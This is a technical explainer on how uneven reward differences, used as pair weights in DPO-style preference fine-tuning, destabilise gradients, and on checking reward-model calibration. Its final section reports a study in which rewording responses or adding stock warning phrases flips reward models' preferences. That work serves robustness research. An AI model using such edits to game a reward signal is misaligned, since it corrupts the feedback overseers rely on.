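# Reward destabilisation in preference fine-tuning: how uneven reward differences disrupt training

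## Preference pairs, reward differences and the loss that uses them

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better by a person or another model. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Many methods also use a number for how much better the response is, which usually comes from a separate scoring model.

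The score difference can disrupt training when it varies a lot between comparisons. Suppose seven comparisons in a batch of eight have a difference of 1, the eighth has a difference of 14, and the training code multiplies each comparison's loss by its difference. The eighth then carries 14 of the 21 units of weight, or two thirds. Even if its score is right, the model learns a lot about one prompt and little about the other seven, and if the score is wrong, the model mostly learns the mistake. Over a whole run, a few comparisons like this can determine how the model ends up behaving, and the loss curve may fluctuate or look entirely normal.

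"Reward destabilisation" describes this problem but is not an established term. Researchers tend to name parts of it, such as outliers, margin variance or, in Rho's *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), "severe gradient instability". In *CompassDPO* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues use "gradient dominance" for a batch whose gradient comes mostly from a few pairs. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that needs no separate scoring model, and tracked the 30% of pairs with the most gradient energy in each batch. Those pairs' share of the gradient energy grew during training, while performance on held-out pairs stalled or got worse. They ran three epochs to make the effect visible, so it is less clear how much of it appears within one. Their loss did not use reward differences, so some unevenness is present even before pairs are weighted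 by score.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label is binary, so getting a graded score out of it takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to work on paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the probability that a judge picks the chosen response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

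P = σ(d), where d = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the judge picks the chosen response is 50% when the reward difference d is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 99.3% when it is 5. Raising d from 5 to 14 adds less than one percentage point to this probability, but if d is used to multiply a loss, the multiplier almost triples. A good part of the trouble with large reward differences starts from this mismatch.

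A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the standard design as a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns the final hidden state into a single score. Training minimises −log σ(d) over the preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and stresses that the data supervise only differences within a prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Raw scores of 8 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore do not show which response is better.

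The loss constrains reward differences only loosely. For a pair with difference d, it is 0.69 at d = 0, 0.13 at d = 2 and 0.007 at d = 5. It never reaches zero, so a reward model that already orders a pair correctly can still lower its loss slightly by widening the gap. Disagreement between labels limits the gaps, and so does stopping training early (Lambert gives a single epoch as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting). The size of d therefore partly reflects how the reward model was trained, as well as how much better one response is.

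### From the reward model to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, uses the reward model directly. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this tends to carry the language model towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point:

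maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, sample responses from π, take the logarithm of π's probability for each response divided by π_ref's, and average. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as π puts its probability on responses that π_ref considered unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

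Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

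r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Both belong to the same prompt, so the Z terms are equal and cancel. What remains is β times a quantity that needs only the probabilities of the two responses under the two models. This is the log-ratio margin, h, and at the optimum d = βh. Putting βh in place of d in the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss:

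loss = −log σ(βh)

It has the same form as the reward-model loss, with the language model's own probabilities doing the job of the scores.

Computing h requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model, summed over the response's tokens. Suppose they have the following values, with β = 0.1.

1. The model in training gives the chosen response −42.0 and the rejected one −45.5. The gap is 3.5.
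2. The reference model gives them −40.0 and −41.0. The gap is 1.0.
3. The log-ratio margin is the first gap minus the second: h = 2.5.
4. Multiplying by β gives βh = 0.25. Then σ(0.25) = 0.56, and the loss is 0.58.

When training starts from the reference model, the two models are the same, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. The example has improved somewhat since then, but its chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start (−42.0 against −40.0), and h is positive only because the rejected response fell further. Lambert calls this preference displacement and considers it one of the core issues with DPO, though he adds that its practical impact is not well known. h alone doesn't show this displacement, because it measures only the difference between the two responses' changes, not whether each response became more or less likely.

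### Two quantities that both go by "reward margin"

The equation d = βh holds at the optimum of an idealised problem. During training, d and βh are different numbers from different models, and using one name for both causes a lot of confusion in this literature.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | What happens to it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference, d | An outside reward model's scores for the two responses | Fixed before the run |
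| Log-ratio margin, h | Four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the reference model | Usually starts at 0 and moves at every step |
| Implicit reward margin, βh | h multiplied by β | Moves with h, and with β if β varies |

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, call |d| the explicit reward margin and |βh| the implicit reward margin. Rho uses the same terms, but his implicit reward margin is h, without the β. At β = 0.1 the two implicit margins differ in size by a factor of ten, so a threshold copied from one paper into code that follows the other can be badly off.

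The two quantities can also disagree in sign. Huang and colleagues give a pair from a public preference dataset in which the reward model's difference was 6.2 and the language model's implicit margin was −5.5. The reward model had wrongly marked the correct answer as rejected. The margin would have had to rise by 11.7 to match the reward difference, nearly seven times the average for the dataset. A method that prioritises pairs on which the language model has the most left to learn would therefore have ranked this one near the top.

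Checking d alone would not have caught the error, because the labels in this dataset come from the reward model, which makes d positive on every pair by construction. When people supply the labels, d can be negative, and a large negative value is a useful warning that either the label or the score is wrong. If the labels and scores come from one model, the only remaining check is to compare them with another model's judgement, and that model may be the one being trained.

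### Where a reward difference can enter training

Plain DPO does not use d. Two pairs with the same h get the same loss, even if the chosen response is slightly better in one and vastly better in the other. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example from combinatorial optimization rather than language modelling, though the loss is also logistic. In one pair, the reward gap is large and the model gives the correct order a probability of 50%. In the other, the gap is negligible and the probability is 8%. The loss pushes the model almost twice as hard on the second pair, although getting that pair right hardly matters.

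The natural response is to put d back in, and there are three places to do it.

The reward difference d can first be used when choosing pairs, since anyone who samples and scores many responses to a prompt has to decide which two to pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) took 200 samples per prompt and compared pairs drawn from different points in the score distribution. A misleading d can do only limited harm at this stage because, although it may bring a bad pair into the dataset, that pair has the same weight as any other.

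Weighting the loss removes that limit. In *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) multiply each pair's loss by d^α, with α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives plain DPO, and α = 1 gives the batch of eight in which one pair dominates. They reason that a large difference marks a distinction worth learning. Rho also weights the loss by a function of d, but mostly gives small differences more weight and large ones less, because he thinks obvious pairs teach little and encourage overfitting. Both report gains over DPO, so the choice to give large differences more or less weight needs its own justification.

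The third place is β or the target margin, which is the margin a loss drives a pair towards. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between h and 1/(2β). This gives every pair the same target, βh = 1/2, whatever its d. Other methods let the target grow with d. If the target is d and β is 0.1, the seven ordinary pairs in the batch of eight need h = 10 and the eighth needs h = 140. Reaching h = 140 means shifting the odds between two responses by a factor of e^140, which the model may manage only by distorting much of its other behaviour. Varying β has a related effect, because β sets how soon the loss saturates and also scales the gradient. β-DPO, for instance, picks β for each batch, but uses the average of h rather than d.

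### Two ways for a run to fail

In the first kind of failure, the optimisation itself becomes erratic. Gradients spike, the loss jumps, and the run may diverge. Rho produced this deliberately. His weight on a pair grows exponentially when d is very negative, so he normally caps it. To test the cap, he swapped the labels on pairs with large reward differences, which made up 30% of the training data, and switched off gradient clipping, which normally limits the size of each update. Without the cap, gradient norms on a 7-billion-parameter model rose by orders of magnitude; with it, they stayed close to those of plain DPO. Rho describes this as a worst case, not a model of ordinary labelling noise. The experiment shows that an unbounded weight can wreck a run, but not how often this happens.

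The other kind is harder to notice because training converges smoothly, but to a result that is over-confident or simply wrong. Over-confidence follows from the shape of the loss. Rho, drawing on earlier work on IPO, points out that if every annotator of a pair agrees, the reward difference that best fits the labels is infinite, and the DPO loss keeps falling however large h becomes. In a dataset with a single label for each pair, every pair is unanimous, so only the limits of the model and the length of the run keep h finite.

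DPO can produce a wrong result even with unlimited data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the optimiser fully minimises the DPO loss. Whether the policy moves towards the better response, away from it or not at all depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data. In the average loss, giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including three copies of it. Weighting by d therefore changes the effective frequencies of the pairs, which can change the outcome even if the gradient never spikes.

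The two failures need different remedies. Clipping the gradient of a whole batch helps with the first by making very large updates smaller. It doesn't help with the second because it leaves the pairs' relative weights unchanged, so the pair that had two thirds of the weight before clipping still has two thirds afterwards.

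## How unequal reward differences unbalance a training step

A preference pair influences training only through the gradient it adds to the batch. Whether a pair with a large reward difference dominates an update therefore depends on the size of that gradient, and for the logistic loss we can derive most of the answer exactly.

### The gradient of one weighted pair

Take the DPO loss for a single pair and multiply it by a pair weight w:

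loss = −w log σ(βh)

The model's parameters affect this loss only through h, so the chain rule splits the gradient into a number and a direction. The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), which gives

gradient of loss = −wβσ(−βh) × gradient of h

The gradient of h is the gradient of log π(chosen) minus the gradient of log π(rejected). The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss, which raises h by an amount that depends on the coefficient wβσ(−βh).

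The factor σ(−βh) is the probability, based on the model's implicit reward margin, of ranking the rejected response above the preferred one. It equals 0.5 at the start, falls towards 0 as the model learns the pair, and rises towards 1 if the model comes to favour the rejected response. Pairs that the model has already learned therefore contribute almost nothing to the training step. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this factor can make the language model degenerate.

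β appears both outside and inside the sigmoid, which is why it scales the gradient and also sets how soon the loss saturates. The weight w comes from outside the model, and nothing in the loss limits it. With β = 0.1 the coefficient takes these values:

| h | σ(−βh) | Coefficient if w = 1 | Coefficient if w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.099 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.438 | 0.044 | 0.53 |
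| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.008 |

Since σ(−βh) stays below 1, the coefficient stays below wβ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) puts the peak for plain DPO at β/2, at the start of training, which is right for a pair whose margin only rises from zero. If the margin turns negative, the coefficient rises above β/2 but stays below β. In plain DPO, then, even a pair that the model gets badly wrong has a coefficient less than twice its value at the first step.

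Rho proves the corresponding bound for weighted pairs, provided that the weight has a maximum and does not depend on the model being trained. The simplest choice, w = d, barely meets the first condition, because reward-model scores have no natural upper limit. The only maximum is the largest d in the dataset, and one new pair can raise it.

A weight can also be unbounded even when its formula looks safe. Rho's weight is a ratio of two sigmoids, σ(cd)/σ(d), where c is a coefficient that drops below 1 when d is far from 0. Both sigmoids lie between 0 and 1, but at d = −14 with c = 0.5, the numerator is about 0.0009 and the denominator is less than a millionth, so the weight is about 1,100. Rho's cap prevents this by setting the weight to 1 whenever d falls below a negative threshold.

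All of these bounds apply to the coefficient on the gradient of h, but the gradient itself also differs in size between pairs. Because h sums log-probabilities over every token, a pair of long responses can have a large gradient even when its coefficient is ordinary.

### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Differentiating the loss with respect to h a second time gives its curvature:

wβ²σ(βh)σ(−βh)

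The two sigmoids add up to 1, so their product is at most 1/4 and the curvature is at most wβ²/4. The curvature reaches that maximum at h = 0, where every pair starts.

Curvature matters because the gradient gives the slope only at the current point, while the optimiser takes a step of finite length. Suppose the loss is ½λx², where x is the only parameter and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a gradient step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηλ)x. Let λ = 1. With η = 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With η = 1.5, the step overshoots to −0.5x but still ends closer to the minimum. With η = 2.5, it lands at −1.5x, further away than before, and each later step increases the distance again. In general, the steps diverge when ηλ exceeds 2. With many parameters, the direction with the most curvature sets the limit. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the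 largest stable learning rate for quadratic losses as 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

Multiplying a pair's loss by 12 multiplies its curvature by 12. The effect on the learning rate depends on how far the pairs overlap. Imagine a batch of 64 in which four pairs have weight 12 and the rest have weight 1, with gradients of h that are all the same length. If these gradients are at right angles to each other, an outlier pair supplies the direction of greatest curvature, and the stable learning rate is 12 times lower than it would be with equal weights. The other sixty pairs then have to train at a twelfth of the rate they could tolerate. If the gradients all point the same way, the curvatures simply add up, the total rises from 64 to 108, and the limit falls by a factor of only 1.7. (This leaves out the curvature of h itself as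 a function of the parameters, which w multiplies too.)

Real networks do not follow the 2/λ_max limit closely. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a small five-layer image classifier with a range of optimisers and compared the curvature at which it settled with the predicted limit. The ratio of the two ranged from 0.79 to 21. It reached 1.6 for plain gradient descent and stayed just under 1 for Adam, after adjusting for Adam's momentum and its rescaling of the gradient. They attribute the mismatch to the updates, which need not follow the direction of greatest curvature. Their network is very different from a language model, and they used the full dataset at every step, but the results suggest that the largest weight in a dataset is not a reliable guide to a safe learning rate. A few very large weights probably do reduce the margin for error in the learning rate, by an amount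 that has to be found by experiment.

### A batch of 64 pairs

Suppose a batch contains 60 pairs with d = 1 and four with d = 12. At the start of training, h = 0, so every pair has the coefficient wβ/2. If the gradients of h also have equal norms, each pair's share of the total gradient scale equals its share of the total weight.

With w = d, the 60 ordinary pairs contribute 60 units of weight. The four outliers, which make up 6% of the batch, contribute 48 units, or 44% of the total.

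The effective number of pairs puts this imbalance into a single figure:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective number of examples in a batch is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For a batch of 64, it ranges from 64 when all the weights are equal to nearly 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. In this batch, 60 examples have a weight of 1 and four have a weight of 12. The weights sum to 108 and their squares to 636, so the effective number is 108²/636, or about 18. *FOSSIL* (2025) applies this measure to training on small and imbalanced datasets, and connects it to a correction that statisticians use in survey sampling.

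| Weight | Weight of an ordinary pair | Weight of an outlier | Outliers' share of weight | Effective number of pairs | Gradient variance relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% | 64 | 1 |
| w = min(d, 3) | 1 | 3 | 17% | 54 | 1.2 |
| w = d | 1 | 12 | 44% | 18 | 3.5 |
| w = exp(d/2) | 1.6 | 403 | 94% | 4.5 | 14 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If the pairs' gradients are independent and equally noisy, the variance of their weighted average is the variance of a single gradient divided by the effective number. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses the same result in reinforcement learning for language models, where a collapse in the effective number makes training more volatile from one step to the next. To match the noise level of 64 equally weighted pairs, a run with w = d would need batches of about 220 pairs, and one with w = exp(d/2) would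 need about 900.

These figures assume the code divides the weighted sum by the total weight. If it divides by 64 instead, the typical size of the update also grows, by a factor of 1.7 for w = d and 27 for w = exp(d/2). With plain gradient descent, this acts like an unplanned increase in the learning rate. Adam largely cancels such a constant factor, but it cannot restore the balance between pairs.

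The number of outliers also varies between batches. If one pair in 16 is an outlier and the batches are random, about 7% of batches contain exactly one outlier and about 6% contain seven. With w = d, one outlier has 16% of the weight in its batch, while seven together have 60%. Consecutive updates can therefore be based on quite different mixtures of pairs, even though the dataset and the weighting rule stay the same.

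None of this shows whether the weights are right. If the four outliers really do matter twelve times as much as the others, the extra noise may be acceptable. In *Stable Asynchrony*, weights correct for the fact that an older version of the model wrote the training text. Each response has a correct weight, and capping it introduces a definable bias. Reward weighting has no such standard, because the weights themselves define what the model should learn. Replacing d with min(d, 3) lowers the variance by changing the objective, so whoever trains the model has to decide whether the new objective is what they want.

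An outlier's dominance is temporary, at least with a logistic loss, because σ(−βh) shrinks as its margin h grows, which weakens its pull. Under w = d, it pulls no harder than an untouched ordinary pair once 12σ(−βh) has fallen to 0.5, which happens at βh = 3.1, or h = 31 when β = 0.1. Under w = exp(d/2), this happens only at h = 62. The weight therefore determines how far the model moves on the outliers before the other pairs have comparable influence, and by then it may have moved a long way. With a squared-error loss, the pull does not weaken in this way, because it is proportional to the remaining distance to the target. The weakening also does not help much with a mislabelled outlier whose margin other pairs keep pushing down, because its σ(−βh) rises and its coefficient can reach twice the already inflated starting value.

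### When weights depend on the model's own margin

So far w has been a fixed number. Some methods instead compute w from h, which changes at every step. Each update then changes the margins, which change the weights used in the next update.

A loop like this can be harmless. In plain DPO, the factor σ(−βh) is a weight that depends on the model's own margin, and it shrinks as the margin grows, which slows further growth. The risk comes from weights that increase with the margin.

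*FocalPO* (2025), for example, multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(βh) is the probability that the model gives to the correct order and γ is an adjustable exponent. This is meant to concentrate training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If γ = 1 and a pair has slipped to p = 0.1, its weight is 0.1. With that weight treated as a constant during the step, the pair's gradient coefficient is 0.09β, compared with 0.9β in plain DPO. If updates from other pairs lower its margin further, its weight also falls, and its own gradient does less to correct the ranking. This helps when the pair is mislabelled, but when it is correctly labelled and difficult, the model learns less and less from it.

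The effect is stronger if the code also differentiates through the weight. The loss is then −p^γ log p. For γ = 1, it is zero at p = 1, peaks at p = 1/e (about 0.37), and approaches zero again as p goes to 0. Below the peak, gradient descent lowers the loss by reducing p, which makes the model more wrong. The peak is at p = e^(−1/γ), so for γ = 0.1 it is at about 0.00005 and hardly any pair would fall below it. Whether the loop matters therefore depends heavily on γ and on how the code treats the weight, which is easy to overlook.

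The loop need not stay within one pair, because pairs share parameters. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive how the implicit reward margin r_j of pair j changes during training. They work with responses of a single token and follow the model's output layer:

rate of change of r_j ∝ average over pairs i of β²σ(−r_i) × (overlap of preferences) × (similarity of prompts)

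The overlap is 2 if two pairs have the same chosen token and the same rejected token, 0 if all four tokens are different, and −2 if each pair's chosen token is the other's rejected token. The similarity of two prompts is the dot product of the model's internal representations of them. For longer responses, the equation has more terms, but they all still depend on the similarity of representations.

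Adding pair weights multiplies each term in the equation by w_i, so an outlier with weight 12 moves the margins of similar pairs 12 times as much as an ordinary pair would. If the outlier's label is wrong, it lowers the margins of similar pairs that are labelled correctly. Under a rule like that of *FocalPO*, those pairs would then lose weight and counteract the outlier less at the next step. The equation allows for this, but Im and Li did not study weighted losses, and it is unclear how often it would happen in practice.

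β-DPO, which ties β to the batch's average h, can form a loop too. Rho points out that its β can turn negative on difficult data. A negative β reverses the loss, so that lowering h reduces it. The average margin falls, and β becomes more negative still.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the closest measurements of such a loop, taken from reinforcement learning. Each token's weight depends on how far the model has drifted since it generated the text. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below half of the batch at step 11. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the deviation that the weights were meant to control stayed at its floor until the effective sample size fell below half of the batch, and had grown to 152 times the floor by step 30. These weights apply to tokens in a different kind of training,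 so one half is not a threshold for DPO, but the measurements show how quickly weights can become uneven when they depend on changes in the model itself.

Computing the weights before training removes the feedback loop. Rho's weights depend only on d, which is fixed before the run, so only σ(−βh), which shrinks the update as h grows, responds to what the model has learned. His bounds also require w to be independent of the model being trained, because if w changes with h and the code differentiates through it, the gradient gains a term that the bounds leave out.

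A drawback of fixed weights is that they do not adjust during training. A mislabelled pair with w = 12 keeps that weight each time it is used, however much evidence against its label there is in the other pairs the model has trained on.

### Measured gradient variance in plain DPO

The calculation for 64 pairs assumed equal gradient norms, and real pairs do not have them. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much the norms vary. They begin by splitting the variance of the batch gradient in plain DPO into two parts. Write s for σ(−βh), g for the gradient of h, and B for the batch size. Then

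variance ≈ (1/B) × [ mean(s)² × Var(g) + mean(‖g‖²) × Var(s) ]

The Var(g) term comes from gradients that differ in direction or length, and the Var(s) term comes from differences in how strongly the loss weights each pair. The formula is exact if s and g are independent, but they are only approximately independent. Li and colleagues put the missing terms at under 8% of the total in their experiments.

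At the start of training, s is 0.5 for every pair, so Var(s) is zero and all the variance comes from g. Var(s) can grow later, but it can't exceed 0.25 because s lies between 0 and 1. Pair weights change this because ws replaces s. In the batch of 64 with w = d, the variance of the weights is already 2.5 times their squared mean at the first step, and this variance has no upper limit when the weights are unbounded.

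Li and colleagues trained a standard DPO model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 pairs, and recorded gradient statistics for each sample. They sorted the samples into thirds by prompt complexity, and separately by pairwise distinguishability (PD). Prompt complexity is the spread in perplexity (roughly, how surprising a text is to another language model) across ten sampled responses to the prompt. PD is the absolute difference between the scores a judge model gives the two responses, so it is nearly the same as |d|. The table gives the variance of the gradient norm in each group, in units of 10⁻⁴, averaged over five training runs.

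| Prompt complexity | Low PD | Middle PD | High PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Middle | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| High | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

The variance of gradient norms is roughly three times as high for complex prompts as for simple ones, and 1.7 to 2 times as high for high PD as for low PD. Complex prompts with high PD have 5.4 times the variance of simple prompts with low PD. Gradient norms are therefore considerably less predictable for some kinds of pair than for others, even when no pair has an explicit weight.

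It is less clear which pairs those are. Li and colleagues define PD as the score difference, so "high PD" should mean an obvious preference. But they explain that unclear preferences make gradients noisier, and on that reading of "high PD" the table shows the reverse. Elsewhere in the paper they rank pairs by difficulty, with the clearest preferences in the lowest rank. If the column labels refer to those ranks, the table fits the explanation, and pairs with small reward differences are the noisy ones. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether pairs with a large d have unstable gradients, because the answer depends on what "high PD" means in the table.

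Margins close to zero keep s close to 0.5, which is a weakness in Li and colleagues' explanation. They reason that when two responses are of similar quality, the margin fluctuates around zero and s swings between values near 0 and 1. For s to range from 0.05 to 0.95, however, βh has to range from about −3 to 3, which is a wide spread of margins. The table is not enough to test the explanation, because it gives only the variance of the whole gradient's norm and does not separate s from g. It also leaves out differences in direction, since two opposite gradients of the same length have the same norm.

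The measurements are only indirect evidence about weighted losses, because Li and colleagues measured gradient variance only for plain DPO. They did train a version of DPO weighted by reward differences as a baseline. It scored 8.20 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 8.15 for plain DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each. How norms would change the balance of a weighted batch depends on whether the outliers have larger or smaller norms than the other pairs. In the batch of 64 with w = d, the outliers' share of the gradient scale rises from 44% to 62% if their norms are twice those of the other pairs, and falls to 29% if they are half as large.

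## Checking the reward model's scores before using them as weights

Weighting a pair by its reward difference makes sense only if the difference reflects how much better one response is than the other. A difference of 12 might come from the scale the reward model's scores took on in training, a turn of phrase in one response, or the random seed used in training.

A reward model's sharpness can refer to its score scale or its input sensitivity. Score scale is how widely the scores spread, which can be checked by comparing the model's predictions with human choices. Input sensitivity is how much a score changes when a response changes slightly, which can be checked by rewording responses and scoring them again. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

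### Score scale

Multiplying every score by 3 leaves the winner of each comparison unchanged, so it doesn't affect ranking accuracy, but it does change the predicted probabilities. When a pair's d goes from 1 to 3, the predicted chance that a judge picks the chosen response rises from 73% to 95%. The effect on the weights depends on the weighting rule. The table compares a pair with d = 4 to a pair with d = 1.

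| Weight | Ratio of the two weights | Ratio after multiplying scores by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| w = d | 4 | 4 |
| w = √d | 2 | 2 |
| w = min(d, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| w = exp(d) | 20 | about 8,100 |

Linear weights keep their proportions, so the update doesn't change if the code divides by the total weight. With exponential weights, one pair can now dominate a batch. A cap has the opposite effect, because both pairs now reach the limit of 3 and get equal weight. The run then becomes plain DPO without any error message. Sigmoid shaping of the scores depends on the scale in a similar way. A target margin equal to d also triples.

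Replacing one reward model with another can have the same effect, because two models with equal accuracy need not use the same scale.

### Why training inflates the scores

A reward model that ranks every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by multiplying all its reward differences by a larger factor k, because the loss never reaches zero.

A few wrongly ordered pairs are enough to stop the reward differences from growing indefinitely. If all the differences have size 1 and the model orders a share p of the pairs correctly, the best scaling factor k is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 when p is 75%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. A large network can memorise much of its training data, so it might reach 99% there and only 75% on new pairs. Its differences would then be about four times too large for the new pairs. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025)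 describes Bradley–Terry training as maximising the margin between the two rewards, which is a fair description only when the pairs are separable.

Early stopping limits the inflation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) stopped training their reward model when the loss reached 0.3, which is the loss on a single pair whose reward difference d is about 1.05.

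Some training losses widen the scores deliberately. Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 models graded each preference from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and the reward-model loss required a larger gap for clearer preferences:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

In the version with the larger margins, m was 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the grade. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the margin helped the reward model on clearly separable pairs but also pushed its scores towards extremes, in a "binary split pattern". Both effects were stronger with the larger margin.

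The formula explains much of this. With m = 3, a pair that already has d = 3 still has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with d = 0 under the ordinary loss. If 88% of judges would prefer the chosen response, the ordinary loss is lowest at d = 2 and the margin loss at d = 5. A split distribution also makes d harder to use as a weight, because d tends to be small when both responses fall in the same cluster and large when they don't, with few values in between.

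### Calibration and temperature scaling

A calibration plot shows whether the reward model's scores are on the right scale. It needs human-labelled pairs that the model did not train on. For a pair with reward difference d, σ(|d|) is the probability the model assigns to people preferring the response it scores higher. The plot groups the pairs by |d| and shows how often people did prefer that response in each group, plotted against the predicted probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the scores are inflated.

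If a model's scores were exactly three times too large, the plot would contain these values:

| Size of d | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement | Size of d after dividing by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 2 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 98% | 4 |

Temperature scaling makes the correction in the last column. It divides every difference d by a single temperature T, using the T that gives the lowest average of −log σ(d/T) on the held-out pairs. Here that would be T = 3. This doesn't change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays the same.

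The labels for this step have to come from outside the reward model. If the reward model supplied them, d would be positive on every pair, the loss would keep falling as T approached zero, and the correction would inflate the scores without limit. Label errors can instead make T too large. At T = 1, a pair with d = −12 adds 12 to the total loss, about as much as 17 pairs with d = 0, so a few mislabelled outliers can push T up and shrink the reward differences on all the other pairs. For this reason, the plot should be checked as well as the fitted value of T.

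The plot is least precise for the largest differences, which matter most for weighting. Suppose 60 of 1,000 held-out pairs have d near 12. If the true rate of agreement is 98%, we would expect about one disagreement, but none or three would not be surprising. The data can show that 99.999% is too confident, but they can't precisely determine how much weight such a pair should get.

A single temperature also can't undo the Llama 2 margin, which adds a different amount to d depending on the annotator's grade. It can't correct errors that differ between kinds of prompt either. A model may be well calibrated on chat and overconfident on mathematics, so each needs its own plot. The held-out pairs should resemble the pairs to be weighted, since calibration can change with the data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models’ Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues,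 2023) studies reward-model calibration under such shifts.

Even a perfectly calibrated d measures how reliably judges prefer one response, which can differ from how much better that response is. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the correctly spelled one, so d will be large even though the answers are almost equally good. Calibration alone therefore doesn't justify giving that pair a large weight.

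### Input sensitivity

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests how easily small edits can reverse a reward model's preference. One method uses the gradient of the score to find the five most influential tokens in each response, then has GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning. It repeats this until the preference flips, up to 15 times. A simpler method adds a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

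In the main results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, from a family with leading benchmark scores, correctly ranked 62% of pairs about harmlessness before any edits. Rewording flipped 41% of these correct rankings, and added phrases flipped 36%. Another reward model, Beaver-7B, was more fragile, with rewording flipping 53% of its correct rankings and added phrases 76%.

The rewording comes from a search for failures, so these are not everyday error rates. The edits are also not always as neutral as intended. In one published example, a measured reply about drinking is reworded to open with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a reader might reasonably like less. An explicit warning could also lower a person's opinion of an answer. Still, a flip requires d to change by more than its original value, and changes of wording alone produced many flips.

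The study detects flips using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the reward model's internal state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier then predicts flips from how these features differ between the two responses. It reached 94.6% accuracy on reworded pairs, compared with 50.9% for the same kind of classifier on the raw internal state. To repair the scores, a second component learns a correction from the features and adds it to the reward. The table shows results for the classifier and the correction on the Skywork model, including on edits from a source not used in training (Claude in place of GPT-4o, or a new set of phrases).

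| Measure | Rewording | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy, familiar edits | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Detection accuracy, new edits | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Flipped preferences restored, familiar edits | 20.5% | 81.3% |
| Flipped preferences restored, new edits | 17.8% | 68.7% |

The correction changed little on unedited pairs, where the model kept 94% to 96% of its correct preferences. It works fairly well against stock phrases but poorly against rewording, the more likely problem in a preference dataset. The detector compares flipped pairs with unedited ones, so it may partly be detecting the editing itself. The drop from 94.6% to 72.5% with a different rewriter suggests this.

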